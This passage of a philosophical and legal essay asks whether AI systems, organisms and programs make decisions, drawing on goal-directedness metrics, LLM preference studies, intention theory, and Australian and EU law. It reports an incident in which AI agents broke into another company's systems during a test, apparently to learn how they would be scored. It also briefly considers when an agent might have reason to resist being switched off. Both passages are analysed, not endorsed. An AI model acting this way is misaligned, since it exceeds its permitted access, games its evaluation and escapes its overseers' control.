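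### What a goal has to bring together

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dennett, thought a stricter rule would exclude thermostats. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, saying that it wants food adds nothing, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Another animal stalks, digs, waits or steals, depending on what it sees and smells. Its movements share no single trigger or form, but each tends to get it food. Someone who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow, which they couldn't predict from a list of its past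 reactions.

A thermostat resembles the sea creature. A cold room closes a switch, and citing a goal doesn't connect this to anything else the thermostat does. McCarthy could object that the goal does connect many kinds of thermostat with different mechanisms, which is why he found it useful. But Bennett asks about the variety in what a single machine does, not what different machines have in common. AlphaGo's policy network does better by this standard, because its moves across thousands of positions have no common shape but share a tendency to help it win.

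Bennett also recommends dropping the word "stance", because it suggests that we can describe a system however we like. He thinks it is a matter of fact whether behaviour has this kind of unity, though the unity comes in degrees. A sceptic could reply that a sufficiently patient observer might replace "it wants food" with a long list of simple reactions, but the list would not lead anyone to expect the animal to get food in a way it had never used before. We can therefore test for unity by naming the goal first, then putting the system in a new kind of situation and seeing whether it finds another way to reach that goal.

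### How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

A yes-or-no verdict is a poor fit for something that comes in degrees, and more recent work has tried to measure it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, from 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues ask how much a goal helps to predict a system's actions compared with treating every action as equally likely. Their prediction favours actions that serve the goal, and they adjust how strongly it favours them until it matches the behaviour as well as it can. The score is the average of

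log(probability given the goal / probability if all actions are equally likely)

For a system that repeatedly picks between two options, one of which always serves the goal better by the same amount, the scores are:

| How often it picks the better option | Score |
|---|---|
| always | 0.69 |
| 90 per cent of the time | 0.37 |
| half the time | 0 |

The middle value is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5). With four options instead of two, a perfect record would score 1.39, since one action out of four is harder to predict by chance.

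This measure doesn't require classifying a system as an "agent" or a "device", so a system that acts at random scores zero instead of passing for a device. But it compares the goal's predictions only with random guessing, not with a simple rule, so a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets the full 0.69 for each decision. Orseau and colleagues do ask whether anything else predicts the system's actions as well as the goal does. Neither measure on its own shows that the system would adapt if its actions began to have different effects, which Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

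In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a different measure for language models, based on how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone has given it. A model may fail at a task because it can't do some part of it, or it may fail despite being able to do every part. To distinguish the two, they test the model on the parts separately, calculate how well it should do on the whole task if it fully applied those abilities, and compare this with its actual performance.

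Most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic performed worse than their abilities allowed. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. An observer who took the intentional stance and assumed full rationality would therefore have expected too much of these models, like someone who expects a chess program never to overlook a move. Both observers could correct their predictions by assuming the system is less rational, which Dennett says we also do with people.

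### Do language models have preferences of their own?

In these tests, the goal came from the prompt. Someone who asks a language model to find the cheapest flight can predict its behavior fairly well by assuming that it wants to find that flight, and could never do so by tracing its billions of weights. But a different prompt produces a different goal, so we learn little from this assumption about how the model would act in general. Describing the model in terms of goals would be more informative if it had preferences that stayed the same across prompts.

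In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and asked language models which of two they would prefer. If the answers followed no pattern, an observer would need a table of the answers for all 124,750 possible pairs to predict them. If a model behaves as though each outcome had a value, with some random variation, the observer needs only two numbers per outcome, its average value and how much that value varies, or 1,000 numbers in total.

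The larger models fitted this description better than the smaller ones. Their preferences seldom ran in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. For the largest models, the chance of such a circle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if coin tosses decided each preference. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest estimated value more than 60 per cent of the time.

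These findings make the intentional stance more informative for the larger models, but coherent answers alone don't show that a system pursues anything. A program that always prefers the longer of two descriptions would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single number for each outcome would predict its choices perfectly. The open-ended questions are better evidence because they test whether the same values predict the model's answers in another kind of task.

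The preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the views a model seems to hold can change considerably with small changes in the format of a question. For example, *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than lives in others when it had to pick one of two options. When Khan and colleagues also allowed a neutral answer, the model's apparent preferences looked very different.

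Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders, so that a model that always picks the first option would be counted as indifferent. This precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't help if a third option or a new wording changes the answer.

People's choices also shift with wording, and we still say people have preferences. But an observer needs a longer description to account for the shifts. If ten ways of asking produced ten different rankings, the observer would need ten lists of values, and none would help predict the answers to an eleventh. How well "it prefers A to B" predicts a model's choices depends on how much of the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. Coherence rose with model size in the 2025 results, so newer models may do better, but researchers would have to repeat both kinds of test to find out.

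### Explaining an incident by a motive

Investigators already use motives to explain what AI systems do. During a test, OpenAI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on computer networks, broke into another company's systems. The independent evaluator METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them rather than stealing the answers.

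One could describe the same incident without a motive, as a long series of inputs and the outputs that followed. The motive adds a reason to group those outputs. An agent that searches for files, tries passwords and messages other agents does three different things, and a wish to discover the scoring method could explain all of them. Bennett would accept this as a use for the word "want".

Treating the agents as decision-makers also supports predictions. If they wanted to know the scoring method, telling them beforehand should make a break-in less likely. If they wanted the answers, that should make little difference, and moving the answers somewhere safer should matter more. Someone who knew only that the agents' outputs depended on their inputs would have no reason to try one remedy before the other.

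But explaining actions afterward is easier than predicting them, because some possible goal will fit almost any series of actions. The motive would have more support if agents in a new test behaved as it predicts. Even then, the test would not show that any agent had compared the results of breaking in with the results of doing something else. Training might have left the agents with a habit of looking for information about scoring. An experimenter could test for such a habit by telling the agents, credibly, that nobody would score their work. An agent that looks for the information to raise its score should then stop looking, while one that acts from habit should continue.

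## Does a decision need an intention or a mind behind it?

Suppose an agent stops looking for the scoring method once it learns that nobody will score its work. Some philosophers would still deny that it made a decision, because they reserve the word "decision" for beings that form intentions, act for their own reasons, or have something at stake in what they do.

### Settling what to do

In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2013) describes deciding to do something as the very brief action of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation may take weeks, but it only leads up to the decision. Mele also believes that every decision about what to do arises partly from uncertainty about what to do.

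This excludes much of what people do on purpose. Haggard, Mele and colleagues, in *Free Will Lexicon*, give the example of someone who unlocks an office door every morning. This person intends to unlock it but doesn't decide to, because the question of whether to unlock it never comes up. The lexicon says someone who intends to do something is at least temporarily settled on doing it. It places actions that follow a rule such as "green means go" somewhere between reflexes and fully intentional actions.

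The lexicon also separates deciding what to do from deciding that something is true. A radiologist who concludes that a scan shows a tumour has decided that something is true. Only the further decision to operate requires an intention to act. Mele's account therefore doesn't cover the engineer's remark that a network has decided a photograph shows a cat.

It is less clear whether an intention has to be conscious. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to report when they became aware of the urge or decision to do it. On average, their brain activity began to rise 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the awareness they reported came only 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that people became aware of their decision about a third of a second after making it. Mele disputes this conclusion but doesn't treat an unconscious decision as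 a contradiction. A system's lack of consciousness would therefore not settle whether it can decide in his sense, although one could still hold that only beings that are sometimes conscious can form intentions.

In a later experiment, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, several seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60 per cent of the time. Mele suspects that the scans picked up a slight unconscious bias towards one button, not a decision to press it. The same doubt applies to the probes that predict, before a language model has written any reasoning, whether it will call a tool. Where the model could mostly override its early activity, that activity looks more like a bias than a settled intention.

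The models studied by Scalena and colleagues fixed on an answer at a particular step, which is closer to a moment of settling. But those models were answering questions, so at most they decided that something was true. An agent would come closer to what Mele describes if it hesitated between deleting a file and archiving it, settled on archiving, and then archived it.

### Choosing and picking

Libet's participants had no reason to flex at one moment instead of the next. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser would say that they picked a moment but did not choose it. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they take an alternative because they prefer it to the others. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets. Someone who may take only one has a reason to take a sweet but no reason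 to take any particular one. According to *The Concept of Picking*, a person in this position has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons.

The bank's program that compares costs can face a tie of this kind. If an applicant has a 0.1 probability of default, the expected costs are

lend: 0.1 × 9 = 0.9

refuse: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Because equal costs don't favor either result, the program needs a further rule, such as "if the costs are equal, refuse". If we count the list of costs as the program's preferences, it picks for this applicant and chooses for every other one. The bank's original if-statement does neither, because it contains no ranking of the results.

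A random draw between "so" and "thus" in a language model's text resembles picking, since either word usually works. In the physics problem, by contrast, there was a reason to prefer the 8, because it led to the right answer and the 9 led to a wrong one, but the draw was not based on that reason.

People often break ties by adopting a habit. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, mentions a shopper who is faced with equally good cans of soup and always takes the one on the left. Someone who saw only the purchases might infer that the shopper prefers cans on the left. A language model that answers "A" whenever two options seem equal could mislead researchers in the same way, so Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders.

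### Calculation and judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, used "decide" for something much less demanding. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of the same name, describes deciding in his sense as a computation, which someone can ultimately program. Choosing is the product of judgment, which can compare apples with oranges without first turning both into numbers. By these definitions, the bank's if-statement and the program that compares costs both decide, but neither chooses.

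The cost program does turn everything into numbers. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of Weizenbaum's book, Angus (1979) observes that we can add apples and oranges once we call them "pieces of fruit", but that no formal rule can determine whether we should call them that. Similarly, the program relies on someone at the bank having judged that costs should be measured by the bank's own losses and should not include the harm to a refused applicant.

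Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even make correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023). He was also willing to consider a computer with a sense of itself "a kind of animal", according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). As Angus stresses, his limit concerns what people ought to hand over to machines. This makes it a poor guide to which systems choose. Angus also complains that Weizenbaum says little in his book about what judgment is, except that calculation falls short of it. An engineer couldn't test a new system for something so loosely described.

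In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith defines judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. He contrasts it with "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel, and counts both hand-written logic and neural networks as reckoning. In his account, a system with judgment also knows that its representations may be wrong, and defers to the world when they are.

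Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from Smith's book. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the file goes to the wrong one. The computer can't distinguish the original stick from "what is in the drive", a description the new stick also fits. The trick would fool a person too, but a person who heard about the swap would understand that the file had gone to the wrong place.

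Current language-model agents complicate the example. If the user mentions the swap, an agent can reply that the file is on the wrong stick and check the serial number of the next one. Smith could answer that a serial number is only another description, which a forged stick might match, and that the agent doesn't care where the file is. The disagreement is then about what it means to care. Drossbucket's reviewer, who got a lot out of Smith's earlier work, could not tell how much of Smith's account of judgment describes a specific mechanism and how much is a sketch.

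Judgment may also be necessary only for deciding well, not for deciding at all. Smith says he uses the word to mean what is missing when we say that someone lacks judgment, for example because they haven't fully considered the consequences. But people who lack judgment in this sense still make decisions. A manager who approves a ruinous loan to impress a friend has decided to approve it, however poor the judgment.

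### Who says what a circuit computes?

John Searle, who ridiculed McCarthy's thermostat, denied that a computer even calculates independently of the people who use it. In a passage New Savanna (2017) quotes, he says that when he adds 2 and 2, the computation is real whether or not anyone interprets it, but that when a pocket calculator does the same sum, its electrical changes count as addition only because people interpret them that way.

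Suppose, for example, that a device produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the device is an AND gate. If low voltage means "true", it is an OR gate, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The device's physical properties don't determine which of the two it is.

Many different materials can carry out the same computation. From this, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, Searle infers that we can view anything at all as manipulating symbols by rules, so symbol manipulation can't be a property that physics gives an object. One could reply that a real computer needs a particular causal structure, which a brick wall lacks. But as Preston explains, Searle thinks such restrictions miss the deeper problem that symbols depend on an observer.

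This goes further than Searle's better-known Chinese room argument, as *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) points out. In the Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers without understanding them. Searle granted there that a machine has symbols, but denied that they give it any understanding. He later argued that a machine has symbols only because we interpret it as having them.

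Even if Searle is right about symbols, a system's causes and effects don't depend on any observer. Whatever we call the voltages in the bank's circuit, raising one input changes the output only if the other is high, and a printer at the end of the wire produces a letter of refusal. The interventions on chess and Sokoban networks also relied on causes and effects, not on labels. So Searle's argument doesn't remove the difference between a system that compares two routes and one that looks up a stored answer. Searle concludes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program by itself can't constitute a mind. That would rule out decisions by programs only if deciding requires a mind, which is the point in dispute.

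### Five demands and three systems

These accounts have different requirements, and a system could meet only some of them. The most promising candidate is a language-model agent like those METR investigated.

| Demand | If-statement | Image classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what to do, which the decision settles | no | no | sometimes, in a functional sense |
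| Commitment that guides later actions | no | no | sometimes |
| Preferences that supply reasons | no | no | disputed |
| Something at stake for the system | no | no | no clear sign |
| Consciousness | no sign | no sign | disputed |

An image classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "fox" 0.4 is uncertain about what the picture shows. Unlike the classifier, an agent can be uncertain about what to do next. For example, it may write down two ways to repair a program, try the first, and switch to the second when a test fails.

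A written plan is evidence of commitment only if it guides what the agent does later. If an agent writes that it will back up files before changing them, a researcher could delete that line and see whether the agent still makes the backup. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing its planned rhymes. According to a standard theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Lindsey and colleagues found a state that caused the later words, but did not establish that it was mental.

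An agent usually gets its goal from the prompt, and the preferences that models express can change with the format of the question. But a goal can still supply reasons within one task. An agent whose goal is to find the cheapest flight has a reason to choose one ticket over another, in the same thin sense that the bank's cost program has a reason to refuse.

Stakes are harder to find in a language model. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for big, irreversible personal decisions that change someone's beliefs and values, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne. Deleting a company's database doesn't change a frozen language model's weights. A record of the deletion may remain in the model's current text, but the user can start a new session without it. Results did change the weights during training, but that doesn't by itself show that the model had something at stake then, because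 a change in weights need not be good or bad for the model.

### Neurons have thresholds too

Brains, much like neural networks, add up inputs and apply thresholds. A typical resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane and fires when its inputs raise that voltage to about −55. If each input adds half a millivolt, around 30 must arrive close together in time. People sometimes dismiss all these questions because a network only adds up numbers and applies thresholds, and the usual reply, an argument from parity, is that if this ruled out decisions, people would never decide anything either.

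Real neurons are far more complicated than this, and than the units in artificial networks. But the extra chemistry also consists of mechanisms, so List's point about cells, that mindless parts don't rule out a decision by the whole, applies to neurons too.

The argument from parity doesn't show that any artificial network decides. When a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap, neurons in the spinal cord add up their inputs and fire, and the leg kicks without the patient deciding to kick. Neurons of the same general kind are involved in the patient's decision to see the doctor, so the difference between the reflex and the decision must lie in how the neurons are connected and what they do together.

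Searle would object that brains produce minds through their biology, and that simulating a brain on a computer no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes anyone wet. On this view, a neuron and a ReLU unit are alike only in a description that leaves out the biology that produces minds. The parity argument can't refute this, because it assumes the resemblance is relevant. But Searle's objection is about what the parts are made of and what they can cause, so it doesn't support the claim that using thresholds in itself rules out making decisions.

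### Enzymes, bacteria and pea plants

Some philosophers of biology think a decision doesn't require a brain. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, say that a system decides when it gathers information, uses it to evaluate different ways of operating, and selects one. They attribute these decisions to "control mechanisms", which regulate the mechanisms that move, feed and repair an organism.

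The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. It moves forward when they all turn counterclockwise, but if one or more turn clockwise, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When its receptors detect that food is becoming more concentrated, the bacterium keeps going longer before it tumbles. The receptors also adjust to the recent level of food, so they respond to changes in it. We can predict that a bacterium moved into evenly rich liquid will soon return to roughly its usual rate of tumbling, however much food there is. We could not predict this if we knew only that it responds to food.

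Bechtel and Bich also describe photosynthetic bacteria that keep time with a set of proteins. When researchers kept the bacteria in constant light, later generations continued to switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm for two weeks, the longest period anyone measured. Bechtel and Bich call this clock an internal model of the time of day and say the bacteria base decisions on it, although they have no neurons.

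Bechtel and Bich's simplest example is an enzyme with two binding sites. When a molecule attaches to the first, the enzyme changes shape, which alters the speed of a chemical reaction at the second. They say that the enzyme "makes a decision", but this seems to stretch the word until it is trivial. We learn just as much if we say that the reaction's speed depends on whether a molecule is attached, which is a decision only in the branching sense.

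They could reply that the enzyme applies a norm, a standard for what to do, that the organism built into it and that helps keep the organism alive. A programmer wrote the bank program's norm, and the program doesn't depend on it to survive. This distinguishes the enzyme from the if-statement by where the rule came from and what it is for, not by how either one selects. If only norms of this kind counted, an enzyme would make decisions but a chess program that compares hundreds of moves would not.

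*Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) discusses a harder case for the sceptic, in which researchers grew pea plants with their roots divided between two pots. Both pots supplied the same nutrients on average, one steadily and the other in varying amounts. The plants favoured the variable pot when the average was too low and the steady pot when it was sufficient. A gambler who can't survive on a small but certain income might take risks for the same reason. *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms* also reports decision-like behaviour in slime moulds and single-celled paramecia.

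Lee and colleagues say their definition doesn't count every biological process as a decision, because it requires mechanisms that measure and evaluate conditions. They don't think a decision requires conscious deliberation, because that would exclude unconscious human decisions, which cognitive scientists generally accept. They also don't think it requires a central decider. A leech, for example, "selects" between swimming and crawling through the combined effect of 21 clusters of nerve cells. If they are right, the lack of a single place in a language model where decisions happen doesn't mean that it makes none.

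Critics require more than an adaptive response. Bechtel and Bich report that Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno require a nervous system, which can have norms of its own beyond keeping the organism alive. *Cell consciousness* notes that many bacterial responses use simple two-step chemical pathways, and that most of these work independently, without a common decision-making process. The blog Evolving Thoughts, in *do bacteria think*, says defenders have "mistaken the metaphor for the model", because a formal resemblance between bacteria and neural networks doesn't prove they are alike in any way that matters for thought.

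The word "decision" fits the bacterium and the pea plant better than the enzyme, because describing what they evaluate helps us predict what they will do in new conditions. That reason applies equally to the bank's cost program, so it doesn't depend on being alive.

### Agents without a life of their own

Recent philosophy of AI contains the same disagreement about life and function. List extends his explanatory standard for agency to free will. He argues that an AI system has free will, in a practical sense, if we have good reason to explain it in terms of goals and options and it controls the resulting actions, even if its algorithms are deterministic.

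In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela applies a similar standard to Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager proposes tasks for itself, writes code to carry them out, and revises the code when it fails. Martela argues that we can't make sense of this behaviour without supposing that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this "functional free will" and says it doesn't imply consciousness.

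Describing Voyager as having intentions is more than a convenient way of talking, because researchers can test whether its written tasks guide what it does. They could replace "make a stone pickaxe" with "build a shelter" and check whether the code changes to match. If it does, the written task guides the action, as an intention should. But the engineers' prompt also tells Voyager to explore and discover new things, so it forms its smaller goals to serve one it was given. Although employees can resign, many of them also form goals in this way.

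Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models aren't autonomous agents. They say a model doesn't continually produce and maintain itself as living things do, doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and isn't the lasting source of its interactions with the world. The last objection is weaker for an agent that works for days without a new prompt, but such an agent still doesn't maintain itself. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough. If Seth is right and deciding requires consciousness, language models don't make decisions, however well they plan.

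The definition in *Agency as a functional kind*, by contrast, requires neither life nor consciousness. The choice between these views matters little for predicting which of two suppliers a purchasing agent will pick, because we can predict this better from its goal and its predictions about price and delivery than from whether it is alive. The choice matters more if someone is about to switch the agent off. An organism that has to keep itself alive always has a reason to resist. A language-model agent would need to get such a reason from its training, or from a task that it can't finish once it is off.

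## How have courts and legislators drawn the line?

Judges sometimes have to rule on whether a decision requires a mind. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), more than $300,000 of interest on a tax debt depended on the Federal Court of Australia's answer.

### A letter that nobody checked

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

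Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, he asked for the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

Celantano then entered some information into a template for bulk letters, and a computer system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. It stated that the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest up to that date. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office then told him it was still considering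 the interest. In May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90, and a year later it agreed to cancel only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office no longer had the power to do this, because the letter had already settled the matter.

All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, offered to settle both the tax and the interest. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich because the tax office had not made the decision its letter announced. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and nobody else had considered the request.

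The two judges took this test from an earlier refugee case, *Semunigus*. In that case, a tribunal member had clearly reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about when it became final. The judges accepted that the test might not suit every legal issue and that people might see the result as unfair, but they considered the circumstances "quite unusual" and unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He asked instead whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano's job was to deal with such requests, he had the authority to grant this one, and nothing warned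 Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. (A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail Kerr's test.)

Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. In his view the official has still made a decision, though not the intended one. The law has separate procedures for correcting mistaken decisions, so there is no need to treat them as if they never happened. If they didn't count as decisions, an agency could disown any letter by producing evidence of what its officer had been thinking.

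Although Kerr wrote about "intelligent" systems, the computer in this case only put information into a template, and nobody suggested that it had evaluated Pintarich's request. The judges disagreed about what it takes for a person to decide. Under the majority's test, if a program refuses applications and no officer considers them, nobody has reached a conclusion, so someone who wants a court to overturn a refusal may find that there is no decision to challenge. Huggins (2018) warns in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that people harmed by errors in such systems could have few remedies.

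### Computers that decide by statute

The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so the ruling stood. Parliament can avoid the problem by passing laws that allow a computer to decide. Kerr mentioned a 2011 law on registering business names, under which a program's decisions count as the agency's own. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for officials. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government*, later found 46 instances of primary legislation with such provisions.

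These laws don't require the program to do anything like thinking. Official guidance quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* applies the term to programs that calculate a payment by a formula in legislation, as well as to machine learning. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that any system making an administrative decision under legislation needs express permission in that legislation. An if-statement can therefore make a legally valid decision if a statute authorises it, and a neural network needs the same authority.

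How the program works matters more when Parliament considers whether to give permission. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Senate committees ask whether the decisions involve discretion or evaluation, and whether the system might inflexibly apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should judge individually. The bank's if-statement would raise this concern, and a trained network might too, because it also applies one fixed function to everyone.

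Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, reports that a bill on disability insurance would allow computers to exercise discretion and even to carry out the "formation of state of mind". Presumably, the program's output would then replace the requirement that an official be satisfied that a person qualifies. The statute would supply the mental element that the *Pintarich* majority looked for, without anyone having to show that the program had a mind.

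Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. A Royal Commission recommended one after finding in 2023 that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, was unlawful. In September 2026 independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and would allow humans to override it. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. A narrower Privacy Act duty to be open about automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026).

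### A credit score as a decision

European Union law focuses more on how an automated output affects people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

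The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and gives the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

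The CJEU did not think the distinction between a score and the act that follows from it protected SCHUFA. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

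The judges' main practical reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring, because it would not count as the decision-maker. The bank would, but it generally couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

Under the CJEU's reasoning, the same calculation can be a decision in one case and not in another. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a cut-off, while at the second an officer studies the whole file and often overrules the score. SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but probably not in the second. It makes no difference whether the score comes from a neural network or a formula someone wrote by hand.

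The CJEU and the Australian judges reached opposite results partly because they were applying different rules. The Australian judges had to establish whether an official had used a legal power, while the CJEU had to establish who owed OQ an explanation under Article 22. That article applies only to decisions made without human involvement, so it would never apply if every decision needed a human mental process.

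The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The European Commission has proposed changing the article in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft among the member states left the change out. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the amendment was not law and Article 22 still applied as the CJEU had interpreted it.

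### What counts as inference

The EU's AI Act has a separate test for whether software counts as an "AI system". Under the Act, such a system operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Decisions are one kind of output, alongside predictions, content and recommendations.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe decisions as conclusions or choices that a system makes, with an outcome that follows without human intervention. If a recruitment program names a candidate and a manager then evaluates the suggestion, the output is a recommendation. If the company applies the suggestion automatically, the output is a decision, though the program may be doing the same thing in both cases, as in the SCHUFA case.

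Inference depends more on the software itself. The Commission takes "infers how to" to refer mainly to how developers build a system. They may have it learn from data or reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs is therefore an AI system, but the bank's original if-statement is not, because the Act doesn't cover rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

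The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems, although people wrote down the knowledge they use. It excludes chess programs that search through possible moves by predefined rules without learning from data. Under McCarthy's criterion, such a chess program chooses, but an image classifier, which the Commission includes, does not. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on an earlier version, found no obvious logic behind the examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

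The Commission never mentions decision trees, but a tree that a program builds from old loan records seems to fit its description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and applies the result to new cases. That would make the tree an AI system, although an identical tree written by a programmer would normally not be one. If an analyst retyped the learned tree as ordinary if-statements, it would probably still count, since people alone did not define its rules, but an inspector who saw only the code could not tell that the rules had been learned.

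Very simple learned systems may fall outside the Act. The Commission excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", such as always predicting the average. It also appears to exclude logistic regression, the statistical name for what the bank's trained unit does. A learned tree with a single test for past defaults might therefore be too simple to count, while one with thousands of leaves probably would not be. The guidelines don't specify how large a tree must be to count.

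### Mental process, effect and inference

The three criteria give different results for the bank's loans, if we ignore the fact that *Pintarich* concerned a government power and not a private lender:

| How the bank refuses a loan | Did someone reach a conclusion? | Is it an automated decision under Article 22? | Is the software an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The if-statement refuses automatically | no | yes | no |
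| A large trained network refuses automatically | no | yes | yes |
| An officer refuses after weighing the network's score against the rest of the file | yes | probably not | yes |

Inference is the only criterion that concerns how the machine works, and it is mostly about how people built the machine. It also doesn't determine whether an output is a decision, since an AI system may produce only predictions.

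The other two criteria are about responsibility, and neither separates a neural network from an if-statement. The *Pintarich* majority examined what Celantano had thought, not what the software had done, because Parliament had given officials the power to cancel interest. The CJEU considered how much the score affected OQ and which company could explain it.

The majority in *Pintarich* and the CJEU would give very different answers about an officer who approves every output without reading it. Under the majority's test, a court would have to ask whether the officer had reached any conclusion, and might find that nobody had decided. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the score is a decision because the officer habitually follows it.
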